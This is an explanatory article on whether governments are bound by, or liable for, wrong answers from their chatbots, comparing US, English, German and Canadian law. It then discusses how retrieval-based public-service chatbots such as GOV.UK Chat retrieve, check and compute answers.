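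Nora's claim is stronger on both points, because she lost a benefit she would otherwise have received and has the answer in writing. The Court preferred written advice partly because writing makes an author reflect and partly because others can review the text. Others can review a chatbot's reply, but no author had to reflect to produce it.

For claims to money, however, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that out in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, drew a disability annuity and drove a school bus part-time. He asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist applied a test that Congress had replaced in 1982 and gave him an official form with the same outdated test. (A chatbot that retrieves an old page makes much the same mistake.) Richmond took on overtime, exceeded the new limit and lost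 six months of payments, worth $3,993.

The majority relied on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only as a statute authorises. Congress had funded only the benefits provided by the retirement statute, which denied Richmond benefits for those six months, so no court could order the payment. Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called this use of the clause a red herring. In his view, Congress appropriates money for whole programmes, and a payment based on a mistaken reading of the rules still comes out of the programme's appropriation. Two justices dissented. The Court noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government it had ever reviewed.

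If Congress wrote Nora's 60-day limit into the statute, the agency has no authority to pay her. If the agency set the limit in its own regulation, it may be able to amend the regulation to excuse people it misled, but *Merrill* and *Hansen* suggest that a court would not excuse her.

A person who relied on a wrong answer can't easily sue the government for damages, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims for misrepresentation, whether careless or deliberate. Equitable tolling sometimes extends a deadline when the other side misled the claimant, but it mainly helps people who go to court late. In *Arellano v. McDonough* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a one-year limit for backdating veterans' disability compensation. Congress can also pass a private law for one person. It did so in the 1980s to waive a retirement deadline for someone a government personnel officer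 had misinformed, but few people who lose $4,800 will get such a law.

### Is a chatbot an "employee"?

In 1989 Congress created an exception for people in Hansen's position, now 42 U.S.C. 402(j)(5). If misinformation from an SSA "officer or employee" about a person's eligibility caused them not to apply for monthly benefits, SSA treats them as having applied on the day they received the misinformation, or on the day they met the other conditions, if later. If this provision covered Nora's benefit, SSA would treat her as having applied on day 20, and she would recover everything.

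The implementing regulation, the Social Security Administration's (SSA) *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, gives the example of a widow who asks about benefits at 60 and is wrongly told by an employee to wait until she is 62. Once she learns the truth and applies, she can ask SSA to backdate her application to the first enquiry. Nora would have to show that she asked specifically about her own eligibility, and that an employee acting in an official capacity gave her information that was incorrect, misleading or incomplete given the facts she supplied. She would also have to show that she did not file because of that information. SSA will not accept her word alone and prefers written evidence, including its own record of the contact.

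A false deadline probably counts as misinformation about eligibility. *Misinformation* (2023), the Social Security Administration's instructions to staff, covers aspects of entitlement as minor as the amount of a benefit, and tells staff to resolve doubtful cases for the claimant unless there is reasonable doubt or contradictory evidence. Nora only delayed her claim, but that should not matter because the statute covers a failure to apply "as of any date".

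The word "employee" is the main obstacle. In ordinary English it means a person, and the regulation refers to what "he or she" knew or should have known. The Supreme Court also narrowly reads laws that authorise claims against the government. However, SSA's computers generate many of its letters, and the regulation lists a letter from SSA among the best evidence of misinformation. The staff instructions also count State Department employees abroad, because they stand in the place of SSA employees. A chatbot arguably does the same when it answers questions that would otherwise go to a phone agent. But State Department employees are still people, and the Social Security Administration's *Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation* expressly widens the word for certain veterans, which suggests that a further extension also needs express language. A court would probably side with the government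 on the current text.

Nora's position is worse because general pamphlets do not count, and the staff instructions treat general information on SSA's website the same way. A scripted chatbot reply arguably counts as coming from an employee, since somebody wrote the words, but SSA could dismiss it as a pamphlet because everyone who asks gets the same text. A language model can respond to Nora's own facts, so its answer is arguably not general information, but no employee wrote it.

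The rule also excludes information from other government agencies. GSA operates America.gov, so a wrong answer there about Social Security would probably fall outside the rule even if a court accepted that a chatbot can be an employee. This exception will protect people less as more of them take their questions to a single government-wide site. If Nora phoned SSA on day 30 and a member of staff repeated the 90-day limit, the wrong information would have come from an SSA employee, as the rule requires.

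SSA could reduce the problem by amending its regulation to cover replies from its own automated tools, although someone might challenge the amendment as going beyond the statute. Congress could remove that doubt by replacing "officer or employee" with "the agency" in the statute. SSA already takes roughly this approach in its rules on late appeals, under which it considers whether "our action" misled the person.

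### Relief from tax penalties

A separate provision, 26 U.S.C. 6404(f), requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from its own erroneous written advice. This provision would not restore a lost benefit. Suppose instead that an IRS chatbot told Nora she had 90 days to file a tax form when she had 60, and the IRS charged her a $4,800 penalty. To have the penalty canceled, she would need to show that she asked a specific question in writing, supplied accurate and adequate information, and reasonably relied on written advice from an "officer or employee". She would still owe any underlying tax.

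A typed conversation easily satisfies the writing requirements, though a call to a voicebot probably does not. The Treasury's regulation defines advice as a response that applies the tax laws to the specific facts the taxpayer supplied. A language model's reply may fit this definition better than a page of frequently asked questions, but Nora would again have to show that a program is an employee.

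She might do better with the general defence of reasonable cause, which applies to many tax penalties and depends on the taxpayer's conduct rather than the adviser's status. In 2021 the IRS confirmed that reasonable, good-faith reliance on its published answers to common questions is relevant to that defence. It would be hard to justify treating reliance on its chatbot's answers less generously.

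### Promises, negligence and complaints in England

English courts may hold a public body to a clear promise or practice under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In a 1989 tax case, *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents*, the court required a statement that was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", and expected the taxpayer to have disclosed all relevant facts. "You have 90 days" is clear, but Nora's argument is much weaker if the next sentence was "This may depend on your circumstances".

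She also has to show that going back on the statement would be unfair enough for a court to stop the department from doing it. In *Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised a severely disabled woman and a few other residents a home for life, and the Court of Appeal held it to the promise. A chatbot's mistaken answer, given to anyone who asks, is much less like a promise. The Supreme Court did accept in *Gaines-Cooper* (2011) that general guidance can in principle create an expectation, but it held that the tax authority's booklet on residence did not clearly support the taxpayers' reading.

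The biggest difficulty is whether the department has the power to pay. A legitimate expectation normally can't require a public body to do something that Parliament has forbidden. If the department has discretion to accept late claims, a court might make it reconsider or, more rarely, hold it to the 90 days. If the regulations allow no extension, Nora will almost certainly lose. The rules vary between benefits. Universal Credit claimants may get up to an extra month if the official computer system was out of action when they tried to claim. The grounds for this extension don't include wrong information, so a claimant could be better off if the chatbot crashed than if it gave a wrong answer.

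HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, generally accepts as a matter of policy that its clear and explicit advice binds it if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts and reasonably relied on the advice. In some circumstances, it will still apply the statute instead. HMRC should state expressly whether this policy covers chatbot replies. The policy would not help Nora if another department runs her benefit.

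#### Negligent misstatement

Nora could instead seek damages for negligent misstatement. If she won, the department would have to compensate her for its carelessness, but it would not have to accept her late claim. She would need to prove a duty of care, a careless false statement, reasonable reliance and loss.

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a non-binding legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published in July 2026. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UKJT, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the statement expressly excludes public authorities' use of AI. Its reasoning on chatbots is still useful, because the ordinary law of negligence broadly applies to public bodies too.

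Under that reasoning, an organisation that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will generally be responsible for what the chatbot says. But Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf. Even so, a department that puts a chatbot on its website and invites questions about its benefits would struggle to argue that the replies are not its own.

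Proving carelessness may be harder. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the UKJT would look at decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than at the false output itself. On this approach, Nora could prove the answer was wrong and still lose if the department had tested its chatbot properly and the error was rare. Her case would be much stronger if staff had already seen the 90-day error and not corrected it.

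She would also have to show that the authority owed her a duty of care. English courts rarely find such a duty merely because an authority runs a benefits scheme, but an authority can assume responsibility for particular advice. In *Welton v North Cornwall District Council* (1996), the Court of Appeal held a council liable after an environmental health officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive work, most of which the law did not require. The officer dealt with them in person, and they had little choice but to comply. Nora's single question to a chatbot is a weaker basis for a duty, though a signed-in service that examined her circumstances would be closer to *Welton*.

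#### Compensation for maladministration

For £4,800, a complaint is a better option than a lawsuit. Treasury rules allow departments to pay people outside the statutory scheme if they have lost out through maladministration, the British term for poor administration such as misleading advice or unreasonable delay. Nora needs to show only that the department handled her enquiry badly and that this cost her the benefit. If the department refuses to pay, she can ask her MP to refer the case to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments and can recommend compensation for the full loss.

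The Ombudsman can't enforce its recommendations. In March 2024 it found that officials had communicated changes to women's State Pension age badly, and it recommended compensation, but in December ministers refused to pay. Departments usually accept recommendations in individual cases, but that dispute involved millions of people and potentially billions of pounds. Australia's federal government has a comparable scheme for loss caused by defective administration, which is also discretionary.

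### The German claim to correct advice

Nora would probably fare best in Germany. Section 14 of Book I of the Social Code gives people a right to advice, and the Federal Social Court has developed a remedy for breaches of that right, the *sozialrechtlicher Herstellungsanspruch*. This remedy puts a person in the position they would have been in had the agency advised them correctly.

Nora must show that the agency breached a duty to her, here by misinforming her about the deadline, and that the breach caused her loss. She must also show that the agency can lawfully repair the loss by an official act, which it can do here by treating her late claim as on time. German courts have used the remedy this way for missed applications and deadlines. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

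The remedy can't change facts. A court can treat Nora as having filed on day 60, but it could not have treated Richmond as having earned less than he did. Somebody in his position would have to seek money damages for a breach of official duty under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the Basic Law, and show fault. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for such claims, held that a social welfare office should have alerted a disabled man's family to a possible pension from another authority. Nora could bring the same kind of claim as a fallback.

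German courts do not appear to have decided how the remedy applies to a chatbot, but it fits reasonably well. The agency itself has the duty to advise, so Nora needn't identify an employee. The agency might argue that the chatbot only gave the public general information, which is a separate task from individual advice under the Code. That argument would matter if the chatbot had merely omitted something, but it is weaker when the chatbot gave a false answer to a specific question, especially since the courts have allowed claims based on misleading official leaflets. The claim would be harder if a different authority ran the portal, because Nora would have to show that the two authorities were connected closely enough for the benefits agency to be responsible for the mistake.

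German law also allows an agency to excuse a missed statutory deadline if the person was not at fault and asks within short time limits. Nora should therefore ask as soon as she discovers the error, without waiting for a dispute about the quality of the advice.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to the ruling, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page that excluded applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and received no refund.

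Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this argument remarkable because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the airline was responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost.

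In a message to fellow private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. This description is fair, because a small-claims tribunal decided the case on written submissions, Moffatt had no lawyer, and Air Canada did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. Other courts need not follow the ruling.

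The tribunal's reasoning would also apply only partly to a government. It based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer, which Nora does not have with a benefits agency. A Canadian court would have to find a sufficiently close relationship on other grounds, and would then consider whether liability conflicted with the agency's statutory duties. The federal government is liable mainly for wrongs committed by its servants, so Nora would probably have to identify careless staff behind the chatbot. An agency also lacks an airline's freedom to honour a mistaken promise, and the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in *Immeubles Jacques Robitaille* (2014), a zoning dispute, that estoppel does not override clear legislation.

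Other parts of the reasoning do apply to agencies. Like an airline, an agency is not separate from its chatbot, and a member of the public has no more reason to distrust one official page than another. Damages also avoid part of the problem with the statute, because Nora would receive compensation for bad advice rather than the benefit itself.

If her benefit were a public pension, she might not need to sue for negligence. The Old Age Security Act and the Canada Pension Plan direct the minister to act when satisfied that "erroneous advice or administrative error" has cost someone a benefit. The minister must then take appropriate remedial action to put the person where they would have been without the mistake. Neither provision requires the advice to come from an officer or employee, so the text could cover a chatbot's advice. American legislators could adopt similar wording.

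### Simplified law and the people who rely on it

In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title term for clear, simple official explanations that neither mention the law's complexity nor reduce it by changing the law. Plain language can mislead when it leaves out a condition. Suppose Nora's limit was generally 60 days, but 90 for people who had been in hospital. An answer of 90 days that didn't mention the hospital condition would present the exception as the rule, and she would have no reason to suspect the error.

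Blank and Osofsky argue that automated guidance simplifies more persuasively than leaflets do. It asks about the user's circumstances, leaves out qualifications and gives a definite answer, so people reasonably think its answer reflects everything they entered. In *Automated Agencies* (2025), they acknowledge that such tools are efficient and easy to use, but warn that the tools can mislead the public and that agencies often make the problem worse.

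Their argument is also about who bears the risk. A wealthy taxpayer asks an accountant, who knows the exceptions and carries insurance, and relying on the accountant's advice can sometimes be a defence to penalties if it is wrong. Someone like Nora, who has less money and no adviser, asks the chatbot and has less legal protection. If the answer is wrong, the government can generally still apply the law as written, and she has nobody to sue.

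Most of the evidence comes from an earlier kind of system. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky 2025) covers federal tools from 2019 through 2023, and Lawsky's *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* notes that the programs Blank and Osofsky describe select prewritten text. A language model's answer could include the hospital exception, a follow-up question or an expression of doubt. It could also include a made-up deadline that no official wrote. The research shows how simplification can mislead people, but it doesn't measure how often today's chatbots do so. The point about who bears the risk applies regardless of the technology.

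Their work helped shape Recommendation 2022-3 of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies operate. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) warns that answers that seem personalised may lead people to rely on them too much. The full text in the Federal Register (2022) says that agencies generally maintain that users cannot rely on automated guidance at all.

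ACUS asks agencies to consider whether, and when, good-faith reliance should be a defence against a penalty or other consequences of non-compliance, and to announce the answer prominently. It also recommends that agencies let people obtain a written record of the conversation, with the date and time, and disclose the limits of the advice when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts. An agency that reserves the right to depart from what its tool said should state this in that record too.

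These requests are modest, and because they are only recommendations, they give Nora no legal right. Agencies could go further within their existing powers by promising not to penalise people who reasonably followed the chatbot's advice. Making up for lost benefits is harder because an agency can't promise money that Congress hasn't authorised.

### Should a wrong answer bind the state?

The majority in *Richmond* had serious reasons for refusing. If officials' statements could bind the Treasury, an administration that disliked a new limit on benefits could tell people the limit did not apply, and the advice would in effect replace the law. With a chatbot, this could happen by accident. If its answers were binding, a faulty update could change Nora's deadline from 60 days to 90 for the whole country without a vote in Congress.

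The Court also feared endless litigation over real and imagined misinformation, and a drain on public funds. A chatbot could make that drain larger and more sudden. If 5,000 people received the same wrong deadline and each lost $4,800, compensating them would cost $24 million. People might also manipulate a chatbot into giving a favourable answer and then claim to have relied on it.

In its last argument, which is the hardest to dismiss, the majority predicted that a government liable for its agents' statements would give "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and that people of limited means would suffer most because they can't afford a lawyer. An agency could easily react to liability by making its chatbot decline every question about deadlines, which would spare Nora a wrong answer but might leave her without any answer.

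Some of this reasoning fits chatbots less well than clerks. The Court thought it unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees spread across a continent, but an agency can test one chatbot centrally and correct it for everybody at once. Claims about wrong answers that were never given are also easier to reject if the agency has kept the conversation. The 5,000 people's loss of 24 million would occur whether or not the state compensated them, and the legal rule only decides who pays for it.

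Experience with existing remedies also weakens the prediction about advice, at least for narrow remedies. SSA has had its misinformation rule since 1989 and still answers questions from the public. German agencies that face a broader claim also still answer questions. Neither example proves that a general estoppel rule would be harmless, particularly since SSA's rule excludes pamphlets and general web pages.

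A sensible compromise would treat Nora and Richmond differently. She met the substantive conditions for the benefit and missed only the filing date, while he earned more than Congress allowed. A statute could require agencies to accept a late claim if their own chatbot gave the wrong deadline, the person asked in good faith, and they filed promptly after learning of the mistake. A chatbot's mistake would still not change who qualifies. People like Richmond would need a different remedy, perhaps limited compensation for what they spent or gave up because of the advice.

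### What a disclaimer achieves

Suppose the chatbot's page carried the notice "This information may be wrong. Check the official guidance." In the United States, the notice would change little for Nora's claim to the benefit, because estoppel would fail anyway. None of the conditions listed in the Social Security exception allows a notice to defeat a claim, although SSA could argue that Nora should have followed the notice rather than the chatbot's answer. The notice could matter more for a tax penalty, since the taxpayer must show that the reliance was reasonable.

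A disclaimer is most useful to an agency in England, where it can supply the "relevant qualification" that defeats a legitimate expectation and can prevent a duty of care from arising. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established liability for careless statements, but the claimant lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". Slaughter and May report the UKJT's view that somebody who merely passes on AI output, and has no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. A benefits department can hardly claim to lack such knowledge when its chatbot answers a question about the department's own deadline.

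Since the UKJT statement, lawyers have continued to advise organisations to use disclaimers, for example in *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). An article in Counsel, however, argues that it is too narrow to define a chatbot provider's responsibility by contract terms and fixed warnings alone. The way the provider presents the service matters too. GDS's statement that GOV.UK Chat gives no advice would carry less weight if the chatbot asked for a user's dates and then calculated a deadline. Under English law, some exclusions of liability must also be fair or reasonable. A disclaimer would not stop the Ombudsman from finding maladministration.

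A German agency is less able to protect itself, because a website notice can't cancel a duty that the Social Code imposes. The notice might persuade a court that Nora should have checked an obviously doubtful answer, but "90 days" gave her no reason for doubt. In Canada, the link to the correct page did not protect Air Canada from liability, though an explicit warning might have made the customer's reliance less reasonable. The pension provisions depend on whether there was erroneous advice, so a general warning should not defeat a claim under them.

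Agencies should judge a disclaimer partly by whether it would have prevented the loss. "This information may be wrong" gives Nora nothing to do except perhaps ask again. "File now, even if you don't have all your documents, because a late claim can cost you the benefit" would probably have saved her 4,800 even though the chatbot had the deadline wrong, provided the agency accepts incomplete forms.

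## Building answers from the rules in force

The chatbot told Nora she had 90 days to claim when the limit was 60. If it used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the mistake could have come from an old page that nobody had removed from the index, a passage about a different benefit, or a sentence separated from the heading that limited it to hospital patients. The model might also have misread a correct passage. Each cause needs a different fix, so an agency or auditor has to know how the software turns a question into a reply.

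GOV.UK Chat is a good system to study because GDS has published blog posts, an official record of the tool and much of its developers' documentation. These date from 2024 to 2026, and some details have probably changed since.

Suppose a household qualifies for a heating grant if its income is £1,500 a month or less, but the limit does not apply when someone in the household receives a disability benefit. Ruth tells the chatbot that she brings home £1,800 a month and has a disabled son, and asks if she can get the grant. She qualifies if her son lives with her and receives a disability benefit.

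### Choosing and splitting the pages

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to GDS's record *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, published in October 2025, a filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which at that time left about 100,000 pages for the chatbot.

The developers' note *govuk-chat: Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* (2026) explains that a configuration file lists the document types the software indexes. Lawyers should approve this list because it determines which official texts the chatbot can present as the law. If it included consultation papers, the chatbot could present a proposal to raise the grant's income limit to £2,000 as the current rule.

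*govuk-chat: Message Queue consumption* describes how GDS keeps the index current by connecting it to the publishing system. When an editor changes or withdraws a page, the publishing system sends a message to the chatbot's software, which replaces the old text or deletes the page from the index. A repealed rule should therefore disappear soon after an editor withdraws its page. However, if the software hits an error that its developers did not anticipate, it discards the message without retrying, so the old text could stay in the index until somebody fixes the fault. A more ordinary danger is that no editor updates the page when the rule changes.

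The software then cuts each page at its headings into passages called chunks, about seven per page on average. This step can separate a rule from its exception. If the grant's page puts the income limit under one heading and the exception for households with a disabled member under another, the two end up in different chunks, and a search may find only the limit. GDS attaches the page's description and higher-level headings to each chunk. These identify the benefit the passage concerns, but they do not supply the exception.

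GDS considered switching to a Google search product in March 2025 but kept its own method, partly because it lets the chatbot link to the exact part of a page (design note *govuk-chat: 6. Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval*, 2025). An agency that wants precise links and complete rules could search for matching chunks of text, then give the model the whole page each chunk came from. Editors can also help by putting an exception in the same paragraph as the rule.

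The Mexican state of Tlaxcala has a chatbot that indexes each of 1,143 official procedures as a single record instead of splitting it. Each record has fields such as cost, requirements and office hours, as the system's architect, Cruz Degante (2026), describes in *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration*. This works for short, uniform entries, but probably less well for a long guide to a benefit.

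### Finding the rule that applies

GOV.UK Chat finds passages by semantic search. A separate model converts every chunk into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. It converts the user's question in the same way, and the software retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ruth could therefore find the heating grant even if she asked for "help with my gas bill".

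A passage can closely match a question and still give the wrong law for the person asking. In Scotland, Pension Age Disability Payment has replaced Attendance Allowance, so a correct answer for the woman in Leeds would be wrong for a woman in Edinburgh. If neither says where she lives, the search software can't distinguish their cases. The chatbot needs to ask where the user lives, or at least say where its answer applies.

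Tlaxcala's results suggest this problem is common. Over eight weeks in 2026, the chatbot handled 380 queries and declined 48 because it found no relevant state procedure. Two analysts who had not worked on the software judged 44 of these refusals correct, since the procedures belonged to federal or municipal bodies. The other four refusals were of valid questions that people had phrased very colloquially.

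In a separate test, Cruz Degante tried to help such people by having a small language model add official vocabulary to vague questions before the search. The system then found slightly more of the state's own procedures, but it correctly declined only 41 of 70 questions outside its catalogue, down from 48. The added words made complaints about someone else's services sound like requests for the state's. A list of terms that signal another body's responsibility raised the number of correct refusals to 54, though the same team wrote the list and the test.

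Once GOV.UK Chat has found similar passages, it reorders them. GDS reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight, so that current and more relevant content moves up (GDS, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). Suppose a news story about the heating grant scores 0.84 for similarity and the guidance page scores 0.80. With illustrative weights of 0.5 for news and 1 for guidance, their scores become 0.42 and 0.80, so the guidance comes first.

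The newest page does not always state the rule that applies. A page published in February may give rates that start in April, while someone completing last year's tax return needs last year's rules. An agency should record the dates when each rule starts and stops applying, separately from the date the page was last edited.

### Routing the question

GOV.UK Chat checks each message before answering. Simple pattern-matching rejects messages that contain a phone number, an email address or a card number. Another check looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate reply. A language model then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, and selects one of a fixed set of responses.

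Ruth's message is hard to classify. If the router treats it as a request for advice, she may get no answer even though the guidance contains one. If the router treats it as an ordinary question, the reply may apply the rule to her income and become advice. GDS says the chatbot doesn't give advice, but promises "quick, personalised answers" in its 2025 record.

Earlier messages can also lead to wrong answers. GOV.UK Chat uses them to interpret new ones, and *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) recommends clearing the conversation before starting a new topic to get more accurate answers. If Ruth had just asked about her mother, who lives in Scotland, the chatbot might apply Scottish rules to Ruth too. People can't be expected to know this, so the chatbot should show which facts it has carried over.

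### Writing and checking the reply

Instructing a chatbot to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite it makes invented answers less likely, but the chatbot can still wrongly tell someone they don't qualify. If the search missed the passage about disability benefits, the model compares Ruth's income of £1,800 with the £1,500 limit and answers that she doesn't qualify. That answer is wrong even though it is based on the retrieved text.

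A model can misapply a complicated rule even when it is given the exception. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules in which one exception cancels another. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong under an invented law on spacecraft certification, each time rejecting an applicant who qualified. It never answered those seven cases correctly in ten runs of each. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrong rejections to four but added 20 wrong approvals.

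By April, the model offered under the same name made only one error on that test. Newer models have since appeared, so the error rates are out of date, but the unannounced change matters to any agency that relies on its own testing, because performance could as easily have worsened. GDS's 2025 record lists a date-stamped version of the model behind GOV.UK Chat, which offers some protection against such changes. The authors work for a company that is developing a rule-based alternative, so they have an interest in the result.

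After GOV.UK Chat writes a reply, another call to a language model checks it before the user sees it. *govuk-chat: GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026) lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things this check should catch. When GDS designed the check in 2024, it chose to cover every category in one call rather than make a separate call for each. *govuk-chat: 3. Output guardrails* (2024) describes the single call as faster and cheaper but less transparent, and warns that false alarms would block good answers. A check like this could pass Ruth's wrong "no", which is polite, relevant and free of personal data.

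Tlaxcala uses a narrower check that needs no language model. The software checks that every sum of money in a generated reply also appears in the official record it retrieved. If any figure is missing, the software discards the reply and shows a standard template. The check caught all 40 errors that Cruz Degante planted, and analysts found no invented fees in the 40 replies that the model had written for real users. That sample is too small to rule out invented fees in almost 9% of such replies.

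The check also can't detect when a correct figure is applied to the wrong case. If an agency extended it to deadlines, Nora's "90 days" would pass as long as the retrieved text gave 90 days for hospital patients. An agency could add a stricter test for negative answers by having the software run a second search for exceptions before it tells anyone "you do not qualify." GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot already took an average of 10.7 seconds per answer in its pilots. A second search would add to that, but a few more seconds seem acceptable when a benefit worth hundreds of pounds is at stake.

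### Published guidance or the statute

GOV.UK Chat answers only from published guidance. Portugal's national chatbot similarly draws on the gov.pt portal's pages about more than 2,300 services, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). Agencies have already approved this text for the public, and it covers practical matters such as where to send a form. But guidance simplifies the law, and a chatbot can't retrieve an exception that the guidance omits.

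Legislation contains a benefit's rules and exceptions, but they may be spread across several documents. A heating grant's income limit might be in a regulation, the definition of "household" in an Act, and the disability exception in a later amendment. A legal database may also show provisions that have not yet taken effect or that courts have since interpreted narrowly. If the model has to assemble an answer from these provisions, it interprets the law on the agency's behalf, and no official has approved the interpretation.

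Guidance is the better source for answering most questions from the public, and the statute is more useful for keeping that guidance current. Lawyers could link each guidance page to the provisions it summarises. When a provision changed, the system would alert the page's editor and, if the change was serious, stop the chatbot from using the page until somebody had reviewed it. Staff manuals could be a third source because they often cover exceptions that public pages omit, but an agency should publish any manual its chatbot cites.

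### A curated collection or the open web

An agency must also decide whether its chatbot may search beyond the pages it has selected. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) evaluated a state-funded but independent service in Iceland that answers questions about the EU. The comparison preceded the country's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume EU accession talks.

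A language model generated 287 questions from the public debate. The system answered each twice, once from about 670 vetted articles written between 2011 and 2013, and once by searching the web. Five social-science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers. They scored each answer on seven criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

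Web search answered the question in 91.5% of evaluations, compared with 48.5% for the curated collection. But reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of the web answers, mostly as untrustworthy. They flagged a source in 6% of the curated answers, but they could flag the vetted articles only for being out of date, so the two rates are not comparable.

In 87% of the evaluations where the curated system failed to answer, it reported that its material was insufficient. When it did answer, it was about as factually accurate as web search, and reviewers considered more of its answers fit to publish with minor edits (87% against 72%). Much of its disadvantage came from a collection that nobody had updated since 2013.

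The researchers also found that listing trusted websites in the prompt for web search raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. An agency that wants to exclude a source should therefore block it in the search software rather than rely on the prompt.

The study has limits for this purpose. The questions did not come from real users, reviewers could see which method had produced each answer, and few answers had more than one reviewer. Questions about a contested referendum also need sources outside government, whereas the rules on a heating grant come from official texts. A web page about those rules may be out of date or describe another country's scheme. For entitlements, the case for a curated collection is strong, provided the agency pays someone to maintain it. America.gov falls between the two designs because it draws on many websites, but only official ones.

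### Asking, answering in part or declining

Even a well-maintained collection won't answer every question. In GOV.UK Chat's web pilot, some people received no answer because the system could not confidently answer their questions as phrased. GDS therefore let the chatbot ask clarifying questions, and its answer rate for in-scope questions has since reached 88%.

A clarifying question is often the only way to avoid guessing. A chatbot could ask Ruth whether anyone in her household receives a disability benefit, and her reply would settle the matter. But in Tlaxcala, 16 of the 30 people who received a clarifying menu left without choosing an option. All 14 who chose one reached the right procedure. Some of the 16 may have found what they needed in the menu, since its options named specific procedures.

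A system that declines whenever it is unsure turns away people with valid questions. Cruz Degante compared the full Tlaxcala system with a simpler version that could only answer or decline. Of 130 questions that the catalogue covered, the simpler version wrongly declined 38 and the full system wrongly declined four.

GOV.UK Chat gives a partial answer when it can't find a complete one, which can help if the reply states what is missing. A good partial answer would tell Ruth that the usual limit is £1,500, that exceptions exist, and that the chatbot can't yet determine whether one covers her. Without the last two points, she would probably read it as a refusal. GDS found that answers its assessors marked as inaccurate had often addressed only part of the question, so partial answers need as much testing as complete ones.

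A chatbot can also mislead when it declines to answer. "I can't find a grant for you" sounds like a finding about Ruth, while "I couldn't find guidance that answers this" describes the search. In Germany and Finland, the authority still has a legal duty to advise when its chatbot declines to answer.

The choice should depend on which mistake would do more harm. If Ruth applies for the grant and doesn't qualify, she loses perhaps half an hour. The chatbot can therefore encourage her to apply before it has all the facts, but it should not tell her "no" until it has checked every exception. For a visa, a wrong "yes" may do more harm, because someone who travels or takes a job without permission can face serious consequences, so the chatbot should meet a stricter standard before telling people they are free to act.

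### Letting coded rules compute the result

An agency can also take the legal reasoning away from the language model. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model only interprets what people type. A separate program holds the rules as code, selects the next question and computes the result. The prototype applies old Danish guidance for close contacts of people infected with Covid-19.

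A Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph represents the rules as boxes, which stand for steps or facts, and arrows, which show how they depend on each other. One step may have to happen before another, make another mandatory, or remove another from the process. At each point the program works out which steps are possible and which are still required. This suits procedures with deadlines, such as applying for a Danish grant for disabled students, where an applicant who ignores a request for medical information will probably be refused.

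A short formula is enough to decide Ruth's grant. She is eligible if her household's income is at most £1,500 a month, or if someone in the household receives a disability benefit. The program must treat a missing fact as unknown, not as "no".

| Monthly household income | Disability benefit in the household? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £1,300 | Unknown | Eligible, so there is no need to ask |
| £1,800 | Unknown | Undecided, so ask |
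| £1,800 | Yes | Eligible |
| £1,800 | No | Not eligible |

The language model extracts an income of £1,800 from Ruth's message and infers that someone in her household receives a disability benefit. The program asks her to confirm that inference, and when she does, the formula returns "eligible". If she had mentioned only her income, the program could not have returned "ineligible", because the second fact would still have been unknown. A RAG chatbot can wrongly tell her she is ineligible whenever its search misses the exception. The table also shows when a clarifying question is unnecessary, which matters if half the people who are asked one leave.

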